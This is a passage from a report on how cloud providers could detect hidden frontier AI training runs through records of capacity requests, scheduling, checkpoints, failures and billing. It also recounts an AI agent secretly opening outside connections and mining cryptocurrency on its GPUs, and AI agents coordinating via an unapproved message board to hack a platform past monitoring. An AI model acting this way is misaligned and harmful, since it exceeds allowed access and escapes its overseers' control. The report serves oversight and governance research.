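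In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, or doubled roughly every two years. In the table, however, training time stops growing after GPT-4. If the trend had continued, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. Instead, it trained for roughly as long as GPT-4 and used about 17 times as much computation, so nearly all the increase in computation came from faster and larger clusters.

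Epoch AI estimates that training runs will stop getting longer at about 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months), a limit frontier runs would reach around May 2027. A developer who commits chips to a longer run gives up the chance to start later with better chips and algorithms. This limit is economic, and a developer trying to hide a run might accept the loss. Spreading a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 270 days would cut the number of H100s needed from 165,000 to about 61,000, but each of those chips would then generate nine months of records.

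A job's length alone does not identify it as a frontier run. Falcon-180B trained for 180 days with about a hundredth of Grok 3's FLOP, and DreamerV3, a system that learns to play games, trained for 272 days with less than a millionth of Grok 3's FLOP. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives an expected training time of about 215 days for a model with 40 billion weights. A provider that searched its records for long jobs would find runs like these. It would do better to search for jobs that used many chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran).

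### Steady use and daily cycles

A training run uses its chips at nearly the same rate day and night. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, training speed varied by only 1–2% over the day, because midday heat slowed the chips.

Inference load rises and falls with user activity. As a hypothetical example, a chatbot with most of its users in one region might need 100,000 chips in the evening and 40,000 before dawn, while a training run on 40,000 chips would need all of them at both times. A service with users on every continent has a steadier load, but it still loses some traffic at night in its largest market.

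Rental records don't show this difference. A customer who reserves 100,000 chips for a year holds all of them every hour, whether or not they are in use, so the allocation looks as flat as a training run's. The daily cycle appears only in measurements of activity, such as power use or network traffic.

Some inference is also steady. Batch services queue requests that can wait and process them at a constant rate, and generating synthetic training data doesn't depend on when users send requests. An operator may also fill a chatbot's quiet hours with such work. Flat activity over several weeks therefore rules out an ordinary chatbot, but not inference in general.

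A cluster's total use is even less informative. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software that assigns Meta's training jobs to machines, reports that Meta's training clusters are always fully used because teams fill any spare capacity with low-priority experiments. A hidden run would not raise the total, so the provider has to look at use by job or by customer.

Published records from cloud companies are of limited help in setting a baseline. Heim and colleagues point to research that Google, Microsoft and Alibaba published between 2019 and 2022 on jobs in their own clusters, and to datasets from Google and Alibaba that others can use to develop classifiers. The research predates the growth of chatbots, so it may not reflect how inference loads vary over the day now. The public MIT Supercloud dataset contains readings from over 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim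 and colleagues caution that researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs in such studies themselves, with standard software and few types of hardware. To tell steady loads from those that follow a daily cycle, a provider would probably have to start with its own customers' records.

### The capacity request

For a job on rented chips, the provider and the tenant each hold part of the record.

| Stage | What the systems record | Who holds the record |
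|---|---|---|
| Request and contract | Type and number of chips, location, dates | Provider and tenant |
| Placement | Which machines the tenant holds and how they are linked | Provider |
| Scheduler entry | Size, priority, start and end of each job | Tenant, if it schedules its own jobs |
| Storage | Amount and time of each write | Provider, usually without access to the contents |
| Faults | Faulty machines and repairs | Provider |
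| Faults | Crashes and restarts of the job | Tenant |
| Billing | Hours of use, storage, some data transfers | Provider and tenant |

The earliest sign of a training run is the customer's request for hardware, and Heim and colleagues' simplest test uses only that request. A customer who wants tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. A big inference customer may rent as many chips in total but can spread them over several regions, so the largest block of linked chips in a request is more revealing than the total.

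Teams inside a company that owns its fleet make similar requests. Meta has described how its product teams submit forecasts of the AI hardware they will need in each quarter of the next five years. Each forecast lists the type and number of accelerators, how long the team needs them, and supporting services such as storage for training data. A central team fits the forecasts to the budget, available power and data-centre space. Senior managers then decide which projects get the chips, and the approved plan becomes a "capacity contract" that promises a team a certain amount of hardware for a set period.

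Meta's planning system also has a field called "Max Gang Size" for the largest number of accelerators that can work together on one training job. An inspector could use it to see where a frontier run would fit.

A frontier run would be hard to leave out of a provider's plan for allocating GPUs. Meta describes GPUs as its most constrained hardware, so a project that took 100,000 of them would compete with other teams for approval, and those teams would know they had received less. But the plan describes the project only in the requesting team's words. If the team wrote "research", an inspector could learn from the plan how many chips to ask about, but not what the team did with them.

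### Placement and the scheduler

Once the chips are available, software assigns jobs to machines. Choudhury and colleagues explain that Meta's scheduler, MAST, tries to place all parts of a training job in the same rack, then the same cluster, the same data centre and finally the same region. Links between regions have about a tenth of the capacity of links between data centres within a region, and splitting a job across regions would make its performance unacceptable. According to Meta's *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), its engineers also gave the scheduler a map of the network so that it could place jobs to suit the network's layout.

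The largest jobs no longer fit in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that joins several nearby data-centre buildings. Communication between GPUs takes 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as it does within a rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building and uses the slower links only to exchange gradients between copies.

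A frontier run occupies thousands of neighbouring racks, all assigned to one customer or team. This placement is unusual, because an inference customer with as many chips has little reason to keep them together. However, some tenants rent whole campuses for a mixture of uses, and for them neighbouring racks are normal.

The move onto those machines leaves records too. MAST allocates all parts of a workload at once, so a large job cannot start on a few machines and grow. If the cluster is full, MAST saves the state of lower-priority jobs so they can resume later, then stops them to make room. A run on tens of thousands of chips would displace many such jobs on the same day, and each would have its own record.

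MAST assigns every team a quota at each priority level and guarantees that jobs within the quota start within a certain time. A team can exceed its quota, but the extra work runs at the lowest priority and stops when higher-priority jobs need the chips. A synchronised run of several weeks could hardly make progress under those conditions, so it needs a large quota.

Other entries in Meta's records would show that the job is training. MAST schedules only machine-learning training, while databases and data analysis have their own schedulers. Each training workload can include separate jobs for preparing data, training the model and testing it. Meta also tracks which data tables each job reads so that it can store them near the GPUs that use them. Cloud tenants, by contrast, choose a region and upload their data themselves, and a provider that rents out bare machines may not see their job queue.

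Filtering by size rules out most jobs that aren't frontier training runs. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted 778,135 language-model training jobs on the company's production platform in three months, or about 8,500 a day. Their analysis of failures in the largest jobs covers 19 jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs.

Sorting jobs by duration works less well, because a scheduler may record one training run as many short jobs. The Salamandra team had to submit a new job to the queue after every interruption. Wan and colleagues describe a run on 1,000 GPUs that restarted so often that it appears as 28 separate runs in ten days. To measure the length of such a run, investigators would first have to link its fragments by customer, machines and size.

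Google's schedulers also produce statistics on job efficiency. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) divides the efficiency of Google's TPU fleet into three parts, which measure scheduling, the running of jobs and the programs themselves, so that engineers can find which layer is causing a bottleneck. A company that measures its fleet this closely has a commercial reason to examine any job that occupies a large share of it.

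### Saved copies of the model

Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the training run's state, so that the run can resume after a failure. The checkpoint must contain the weights and a running record of past gradients. A common update rule keeps this record as two running averages per weight, so at four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight.

1. A model with 10¹² weights has a state of 10¹² × 12 bytes = 12 TB.
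2. A save every half hour means 48 saves a day.
3. The run writes 48 × 12 TB = 576 TB a day, an average of about 6.7 GB/s.

Over 100 days the checkpoints add up to 57.6 petabytes (PB), but a developer can delete old ones and keep only a few at a time. The bill for stored data might then show only tens of terabytes, so the provider would have to look at the amount of data written.

Inference, by contrast, mostly reads from storage. A unit serving the same model reads about 2 TB of weights when it starts, at two bytes per weight, and seldom writes a comparable amount. Backups, video archives and scientific simulations can write hundreds of terabytes a day, so the volume of a training run's writes is not unusual by itself for a large cloud. A regular series of 12 TB writes from machines full of AI chips is harder to explain as anything but training.

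The biggest runs need to save checkpoints more often than every half hour. Salpekar and colleagues found that Meta's training on 100,000 GPUs failed about every 18 minutes, so a run that saved every 30 minutes would often fail before the next save. Saving every five minutes would raise the daily total of checkpoint data to about 3.5 PB for the same model.

The volume of checkpoint data gives developers a good reason to keep most checkpoints out of remote storage. ByteDance saves them in the main memory and on the local disks of the training machines, with backup copies on other machines in the same job. Wan and colleagues report that this allows a checkpoint at every training step and slows the run by less than 0.9%. This method also avoids the slow frontend network and failures of the storage service. A provider that monitored only its storage service would miss nearly all of these checkpoints.

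Developers still need some durable copies, for example to test the model during training or to recover from the loss of a whole building. Saving one 12 TB copy of the trillion-weight model a day would add up to 1.2 PB over 100 days if the developer kept them all. That is a 48th of the volume in the half-hourly example and would be easy to overlook among a large customer's other data. Storage records can therefore support a suspicion of training, but the absence of large writes is weak evidence that none took place.

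### Failures and repairs

Meta reported that a Llama 3 training job on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the job, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the GPUs or their memory. Because the machines train in step, a fault in one GPU can force the whole job to restart.

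The 466 interruptions, which include planned stops and software bugs, averaged one every 2.8 hours. Wan and colleagues cite this interval as the time between hardware failures, but hardware problems alone caused an interruption about every four hours.

In newer accounts, the problem grows with scale. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure for jobs on 1,024. Salpekar and colleagues describe the training on 100,000 GPUs and a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The table uses an assumed eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

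| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM360 K2 | 480 | about a week (hardware problems only) |
| Meta, 2024 or earlier | 1,024 | 7.9 hours |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 2.8 hours |
| Meta, 2026 account | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours |
| Meta, 2026 account | about 100,000 | 18 minutes |

Meta's machines became more reliable between the third and fourth rows, partly because engineers isolated faulty GPUs more aggressively. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a 100,000-GPU cluster would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. The figure for 100,000 GPUs is worse than that. For both figures to be right, the larger cluster's servers must have failed more often or held fewer GPUs each.

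Together they give a range of 47 to 132 interruptions a day for the Grok 4-sized run on 165,000 GPUs, or about 4,700 to 13,000 over 100 days. Using half as many chips for twice as long would give roughly the same total, because failures depend on the number of machines multiplied by the days they run.

Some interruptions don't require a repair. Among ByteDance's 19 largest jobs, automatic checks found and removed a faulty machine in 32.5% of failures, restarting the job was enough in 22.7%, and undoing a recent code change fixed 9.2%. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery from such failures, cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures. On newer chips, some memory errors crash the program but leave the GPU usable. If about a third of the interruptions in the Grok 4-sized run led the provider to remove a machine, it would have to check,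 repair or replace between 1,500 and 4,300 machines in 100 days.

The number of repairs does not show whether a tenant is running training or inference. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on failures in large inference services, cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. If those rates apply to servers, the 20,600 servers of the Grok 4-sized run would have 1,400 to 3,400 failures in 100 days, whatever the tenant ran on them.

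The effect of a failure is more distinctive. When a machine in a conventional training run fails, activity drops on every chip in the job and resumes minutes later, whereas in an inference service the other copies of the model keep working. A provider could find this pattern by comparing the time of each repair ticket with the power or traffic readings of the customer's other machines. A run on 165,000 chips would average about 47 such drops a day even at the lower of Meta's two failure rates.

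Developers are shortening the stops caused by failures. Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronised restart on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the run spent 44% of its time on useful training. Their method takes only the affected copy of the model offline, usually thousands of GPUs, while the other copies continue training. That cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. An outside observer would see shorter whole-job stops, but a block of several thousand GPUs would still go offline and return together.

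Restarts can also involve the scheduler. In the simplest method that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud after a failure and requests them again, which can take up to five minutes. A log of such restarts would contain the same large request many times a day. It is faster to keep a few spare machines ready and swap them in. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time, and the 480-GPU run kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use. A customer that holds idle spares next to a large block of busy machines is probably running a job that cannot run with one missing.

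Meta's diagnostic tool collects even stronger evidence. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it gathers data from all the GPUs in a job and works out which are waiting for which others. These data directly show which chips take part in the same gradient exchange, so they could establish the size of the run. But they belong to whoever runs the training software and stay in the machines' memory only temporarily, so a cloud provider would not normally have them.

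Most failures need little human attention, so repair records may be complete even if no technician has linked them to a single job. Llama 3's developers needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, because automatic systems handled the other failures. The exceptions at Meta included silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this general type to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

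### Billing

Billing records cover the whole run. According to Heim and colleagues, providers charge for on-demand machines in increments of seconds to hours and for reserved machines in increments of days to months. They also measure, and sometimes charge for, data entering and leaving a cluster. No major provider publishes its exact procedures, but all of them need accurate records to bill customers.

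At the rental prices Denain and Wu used, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the 165,000-chip run would cost between $590 million and $1.2 billion over 100 days. The 33,000-chip run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $120 million to $240 million. Few customers spend that much, so searching the largest accounts would not take long.

A provider searching for training runs of a given size in FLOP has to choose a period to search, and that choice changes which customers appear in the results. For example, it could list every customer whose chips could have completed 10²⁶ FLOP in that period at peak speed, though no real run reaches peak speed.

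| Period | H100s needed to appear on the list |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 11,600 |
| 270 days | 4,300 |
| 365 days | 3,200 |

With a 100-day period, the list would miss a developer that used 8,000 chips for a year at 40% utilisation, or about 10²⁶ FLOP in total. With a full year, it would include every customer that steadily rents 3,200 chips, many of which run inference. The provider could use the longer period and then remove customers whose activity follows a daily cycle or whose machines do not share a fast network.

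If a customer rents the same chips before and after a training run, the bill does not show when the run began or ended. Frontier developers often rent chips for years and move them between training, research and inference. In those cases, the start and end of a run appear only in activity readings or the developer's own scheduler.

Owners that run their own jobs keep internal accounts instead of sending invoices. At Meta, engineers must choose a budget to charge when they start a training job, and the company breaks down usage and cost by budget and type of model. Managers might use these accounts to find a run that a single team hid from them, since the cost would appear in some budget. The accounts would be less useful if the managers had approved the run under another name.

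Heim and colleagues found that providers typically keep records for as long as regulations or business needs require. Financial records probably outlast second-by-second readings of power and chip activity, which take up far more space and lose most of their value once engineers have fixed a fault. An investigator who learns of a run a year after it ended may still be able to find out how many chips the customer rented, but not whether they all stopped at the same moments.

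## Which staff would notice, and what past cases show

Someone reading a provider's records can discover a hidden run only if they have that possibility in mind. Most people who read these records do so to sell capacity, fix machines or collect payment. To expose the run, an employee would have to notice that the job was large, learn that it was training, and have both a reason and a way to tell someone who could act.

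Staff would easily notice a job on 165,000 chips, but frontier training is not suspicious at a company that rents out chips for that purpose. A run is usually improper because of something outside the data centre, such as a missing report to a regulator, which few of the provider's employees would know about.

The table shows what eight groups of staff would see if a tenant trained a frontier model on rented chips.

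| Staff | What they see in ordinary work | What they could infer | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and account managers | Contracts, the customer's plans | Size and stated purpose | Whether the stated purpose is true |
| Capacity planners | Number, type and location of the chips requested | Whether the block is big enough for a frontier run | What the customer does with the chips |
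| Reliability and support engineers | Faults, replacements, customers' questions | Training, if thousands of machines stop together | The model and its data |
| Network operators | Traffic between machines, overloaded links | Which machines work on one job | The contents of the traffic |
| Data-centre technicians | Racks, cables, faulty parts | That one user fills a hall | What the machines are running |
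| Security and abuse teams | Attacks, suspicious connections, complaints | That a customer has broken the rules | Jobs that cause no alarm or complaint |
| Finance | Invoices, payments, forecasts | Chip-hours and cost | The purpose of the job |
| Executives | Competing requests for scarce chips | Which customers get the most, and why they say they need it | Details missing from the summaries |

### Selling and allocating chips

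Account managers probably know the most about a large tenant's plans. Amazon advertised for a manager to lead its dealings with an unnamed frontier AI developer that spends billions of dollars a year on infrastructure. The manager connects the developer with more than ten Amazon teams and coordinates capacity planning for training and inference. Another Amazon advertisement, *Sr. Technical Program Manager, AWS Strategic Accounts*, describes an account team for a leading AI model provider, with specialists in capacity, networking, data pipelines and model serving. People who help a customer design its network and data pipelines would almost certainly learn that it trains models.

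The specialists learn a workload's purpose from the customer, however, who could lie about it or decline their help. They might still notice a mismatch if, for example, a customer asked for 165,000 chips on one fast network to run a chatbot.

They would then have to question a valuable customer. The 165,000-chip run alone would bring in at least $590 million. The manager in Amazon's advertisement has revenue targets of several billion dollars a year and is expected to keep problems from reaching senior executives. Those problems are presumably complaints about service, but a manager with these goals has little incentive to ask awkward questions.

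Capacity planners receive requests for chips before the jobs start. Amazon advertised for a planner for Trainium, its own AI chip, to take in customers' requests, work out how Amazon could meet them, and prepare options for vice-presidents. Several people would therefore see a request for tens of thousands of linked chips, but they would know its purpose only from what the customer or the account team told them.

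A frontier run would be even more conspicuous at a smaller provider. *Director, On-Demand Capacity Planning*, a job advertisement from Nscale, which rents out AI chips, describes a manager who tracks the use of every megawatt and decides who gets chips when there are too few. At a company like this with 200,000 chips, the 165,000-chip run would be most of the business. But the director's job is to keep the chips earning money, so a customer who kept them busy for months would count as a success.

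Some planners work only on government customers. Amazon's *Senior Technical Program Manager, EC2 Capacity Customer Experience* describes planning for a separate group of cloud services with special access and security rules. A government agency that trained a model there would still need a planner, chips and a building. Fewer employees would probably see the request, and secrecy rules could prevent them from discussing it.

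When chips are scarce, executives decide who gets them. Newsquawk, a financial newswire, relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Amazon's cloud business had told its own engineering teams to use fewer AI chips so that customers would have enough. If the report is right, even ordinary internal work was under pressure to give up chips, and a very large project would have needed a senior supporter who knew how many chips it used and why its leaders said they needed them.

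### Keeping the machines running

Reliability engineers look after machines more than jobs, and software does much of the routine work. Fortune (2025) reported that Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, continuously tracks the condition of its chips, circuit boards and complete systems. If its software detects a chip that may soon fail, it shuts the chip down and starts another in its place, so many replacements need no human decision.

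An engineer who investigates a series of faults could learn more about the workload, because a conventional training run stops as a whole when one machine fails. A customer would also reveal that it was training a model if it asked support engineers why its gradient synchronisation kept stalling. A customer that wanted to keep a run secret would have to solve such problems without help, which could delay the run.

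Network staff have the best independent view of a job's extent because they can see which machines exchange data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, employs forecasters who analyse network demand and look for bottlenecks so that the company buys equipment in time. If a frontier run overloaded the links between blocks of chips, network staff would see it as a need for more capacity. Once they had supplied it, they would have no operational reason to ask what the traffic was for.

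Data-centre technicians are physically closest to the run but may know the least about it. The repairs estimated earlier for the Grok 4-sized run come to only 15 to 43 machines a day, shared among several shifts. Technicians who installed the racks would know that one customer had taken over several halls, but they would not learn from repairing the machines what the customer was running.

These groups do talk to each other. Amazon's job advert *Senior Software Development Engineer, EC2 Trainium AI Infra* (2026) describes an engineer who would work with the capacity, hardware and data-centre teams to run the systems that supply AI servers to customers. That engineer could combine information about a request's size, location and faults. But the teams cooperate to keep servers available, so they would normally discuss a computing job's purpose only when it affected that work.

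### Security, abuse and finance

Security teams look for intruders, stolen accounts and connections to suspicious addresses. Abuse teams deal with customers who break the terms of service, for example by sending spam or hosting illegal material. Neither team would have much reason to investigate a customer that pays its bills and trains a model on its own data. They might find a hidden run if the customer had opened its account under a false identity, or if someone outside complained.

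Even if these teams looked, they could not answer every question. Heim and colleagues conclude that without the customer's code and data, providers cannot currently check finer details of a training job such as what kind of data the customer trained on or whether it tested the model for a particular ability. Contracts and privacy law also limit what staff may open.

Finance staff know the size of a job more precisely than most colleagues because they bill for it. They would question whether a little-known company could pay a bill of several hundred million dollars, but a well-funded AI developer with the same bill would look like a normal customer. Any questions would be about money, and a customer could answer them honestly without mentioning a training run.

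### When the provider trains the model itself

A provider that trains its own model needs no sales contract or invoice, and its abuse team has no customer to investigate. The project may also have a code name. Companies routinely use these for unreleased products, so an engineer could spend months replacing machines for the project and consider the secrecy normal.

But colleagues compete for the same chips. Amazon posted a job for a manager to secure GPUs for its consumer businesses, including its shops, advertising and Alexa, where demand was two to three times the supply. The manager contributes to monthly reviews for senior staff, where the loss of 165,000 chips would be hard to ignore.

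Planners at an AI developer are also more likely than a cloud provider's planners to know what a job is for. OpenAI advertised for someone to forecast its demand for computing power across training, inference, research, products and business customers. A planner there would have to count a frontier run in one of these categories. If the people hiding the run listed it as research, that would be misleading, but the planner would find it hard to challenge.

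The engineers who write the training code and prepare the data know for certain what the run is for. They may not know that it is unlawful or breaks an agreement, since employees usually leave legal questions to the company's lawyers. If they do know, telling a manager achieves nothing when management ordered the run. They would have to go to a regulator, an inspector or the press, and risk their jobs. Baker and colleagues' doubts about whistleblower programmes apply most strongly to these engineers.

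A tenant's staff face the same choice, but the provider's staff can report a suspicious customer to their own managers without accusing their employer, and the company might welcome the warning. When the provider itself is hiding the run, its staff know more about it, but reporting it means accusing their employer.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The documented cases below show how companies learned about uses of their machines that they had not known about or approved. None of them concerns a hidden frontier run.

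On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported claims by several people that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. AP had published its own investigation of the military's use of Microsoft's technology in February (*Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit the use that the Guardian described.

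On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some services for the unit (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He wrote that the reviewers had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the customer's content, and had found information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

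Such records would have existed without a newspaper's questions, but the review began only after journalists gave an account of what the storage was for. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He did not say whether any employee had raised the matter internally before the press did.

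For a hidden training run, the closest parallel to the Microsoft case would be a provider that knew how many chips a customer used but learned from a leak what they were for. The parallel is imperfect because a provider could recognise training from chip readings and traffic records without opening any content, while no similar reading would have shown Microsoft that stored files contained intercepted calls.

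The response was also slow. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's report and Smith's message, half the length of a 100-day training run. By then, the unit had already moved its data, in early August, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting cited by GeekWire. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon had responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

A developer could not move a frontier run as easily. A 12 TB checkpoint is small enough to copy to another provider, but the developer would then need another 165,000 linked chips at short notice. The developer could be stopped before finding them, though it would still have the partly trained model.

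### A training agent that mined cryptocurrency

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training ROME, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and run code), when the agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. This set off internal security alarms. The company knew about the training job but did not expect this behaviour.

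According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the researchers first suspected that a badly configured firewall or an intruder had caused the alarms. When the alarms returned during several training runs with no clear pattern, the team compared firewall timestamps with its training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one incident, the agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. In another, it had used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

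The agent used GPUs already allocated to the team, so it did not need to ask a capacity planner for more. Its outbound traffic exposed it. A hidden frontier run, by contrast, would need an enormous allocation, but nearly all its traffic would stay among its own chips, where a firewall at the edge of the network would not detect it.

The team could explain the alarms because it had both the firewall records and the training logs. In a public cloud, the provider may hold the firewall records while the tenant keeps the logs, and a tenant with something to hide would not volunteer them. The researchers disclosed the incident themselves, so the case does not show how often such behaviour goes unreported.

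OpenAI had a larger failure in July 2026. Its agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research institute METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

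### Amazon's search for idle chips

Amazon's attempt to allocate its own GPUs shows how little a large company may know about how its chips are used. Data Center Dynamics, citing Business Insider, reported that in early 2024 some employees in Amazon's retail division went months without GPUs and so could not launch projects. In July 2024, the company started Project Greenland to manage the supply.

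Some chips went unused during the shortage. Amazon's *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland*, an advertisement for a job on the project, reports that 15% to 30% of allocated GPU capacity was idle. Teams held their own GPUs and could not always use them fully because their needs varied or their jobs finished early. The project's staff look for such waste across the company and report the main figures to senior executives.

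Project Greenland gives executives a better view of which teams use their chips, but it targets idle chips. A training run keeps its chips busy around the clock, so a team hiding one could look like one of the most efficient in the company.

The idle chips would not be enough for a frontier run either. In a division with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an idle share of 15% to 30% would be 15,000 to 30,000, fewer than the 33,000 needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. They would also be too scattered among teams for a conventional run.

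## What providers may inspect and must report

When a cloud employee becomes suspicious of a customer's use of 165,000 chips, contracts and privacy law limit what the employee may look at, and export and AI law determine whether the company must tell a government what it finds. As of late 2026, providers have enough information to recognise most frontier runs, but few laws require them to report one unless the customer has ties to China or another embargoed country.

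### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al.) argues that governments rely too heavily on what AI developers report about themselves. A cloud provider already has records of the hardware, serves several developers at once, and can identify the few customers large enough to matter. Similarly, banks identify customers, keep records and ask about odd transactions to combat money laundering. The paper proposes four roles for providers.

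| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, but not against expert, well-funded attackers |
| Record keeper | Keep data on who used which chips, and for how long | High, since providers already do this |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities, the type of job and its size | Likely for large jobs, but impossible for details of code and data |
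| Enforcer | Refuse, slow or cut off access | High for a whole account, but impossible for one particular model |

Verification matters most for finding a hidden run. The paper outlines a process for it.

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It collects readings from known jobs on each configuration.
3. It uses those readings to set thresholds or train a classifier.
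4. It identifies every customer who wants such a configuration, asks what they intend to run, checks the answer against the readings and investigates unclear cases.

Billing records give only an upper limit on a job's size. The paper suggests also multiplying by each chip's recorded utilisation to get a closer figure. The provider would need finer counters than Nvidia's basic utilisation reading, which would make the result too high.

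Heim and colleagues present this as a concept, not a policy ready for adoption. Classifiers will go out of date as model designs and chips change. Customers may disguise a job, divide it among providers or submit forged identity documents, which AI makes easier to produce. The approach also depends on frontier training continuing to need very large data centres.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Kimpson's monitor caught most disguised training in their 2026 tests, which partly addresses the worry about disguise. But the researchers ran every job themselves, on at most eight chips, so the tools may not be as accurate in a working cloud.

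In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) build on the proposal and conclude that providers could probably also detect a run that a developer had split up to avoid a threshold. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, that each knows who its customers are, and that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator. They acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part and consider the main obstacle political. Their conclusion therefore describes what providers could do under laws that most countries have not passed.

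### What contracts and encryption hide

Heim and colleagues found that providers open customers' data without permission only when they must do so to keep a cluster working or comply with the law. A court order can therefore give investigators access that the provider's own staff do not normally have.

Confidential computing can block that access too. Many recent processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that keeps a customer's code and data unreadable to the company that owns the machine. A provider that receives a court order would then have no readable copy to hand over.

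The table compares what a provider can learn under three kinds of rental.

| Information | Ordinary rental | Customer administers the whole machine | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, weights and training data | Off limits by contract | Off limits by contract | Unreadable |
| Activity readings from the chip | Available to the provider | Under the customer's control | Possibly unavailable |
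| Traffic between machines | Volume, timing and addresses | Volume, timing and addresses | Volume, timing and addresses |
| Power draw at the rack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of chips and hours rented | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network even when customers administer their own machines. The last three rows of the table list the evidence that best reveals a large synchronised run, so confidential computing hides what a model is learning much better than it hides the training itself.

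The same hardware could also help an honest customer. A trusted execution environment can issue a signed statement about the software it is running, and the customer decides who receives it. A developer might use this to prove to a regulator that it ran a safety test or did not use a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use. One published method for checking training data still requires the customer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

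### The rescinded American reporting rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required owners of computing clusters to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that had links faster than 100 Gbps and could perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That capacity equals about 100,000 H100s, three times as many as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs for 100 days, so a reportable run could have taken place on a cluster too small to report.

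The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models of that size. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of all foreign customers and their ultimate owners. Heim and colleagues record criticism that checks this broad would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American clouds less competitive. They favour checking only customers who use frontier-scale computing power, but want the checks to cover domestic customers too.

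President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposed rule became final, and no final version appears to have followed. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, though the identity checks also rested on an order from January 2021. Cloud providers collect most identity details to bill customers and prevent fraud, so Seferis and Fist's statement that providers already have to verify their customers' identities is too strong a description of American law in general.

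Even if the Commerce Department had finished the rule, providers would not have had to report American customers. The government would have learned of a domestic run from the developer, the party with a reason to hide it.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

Export controls created a stronger duty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS concluded that selling computing capacity was not an export because the customer received no goods, software or technology. It repeated this view in 2014.

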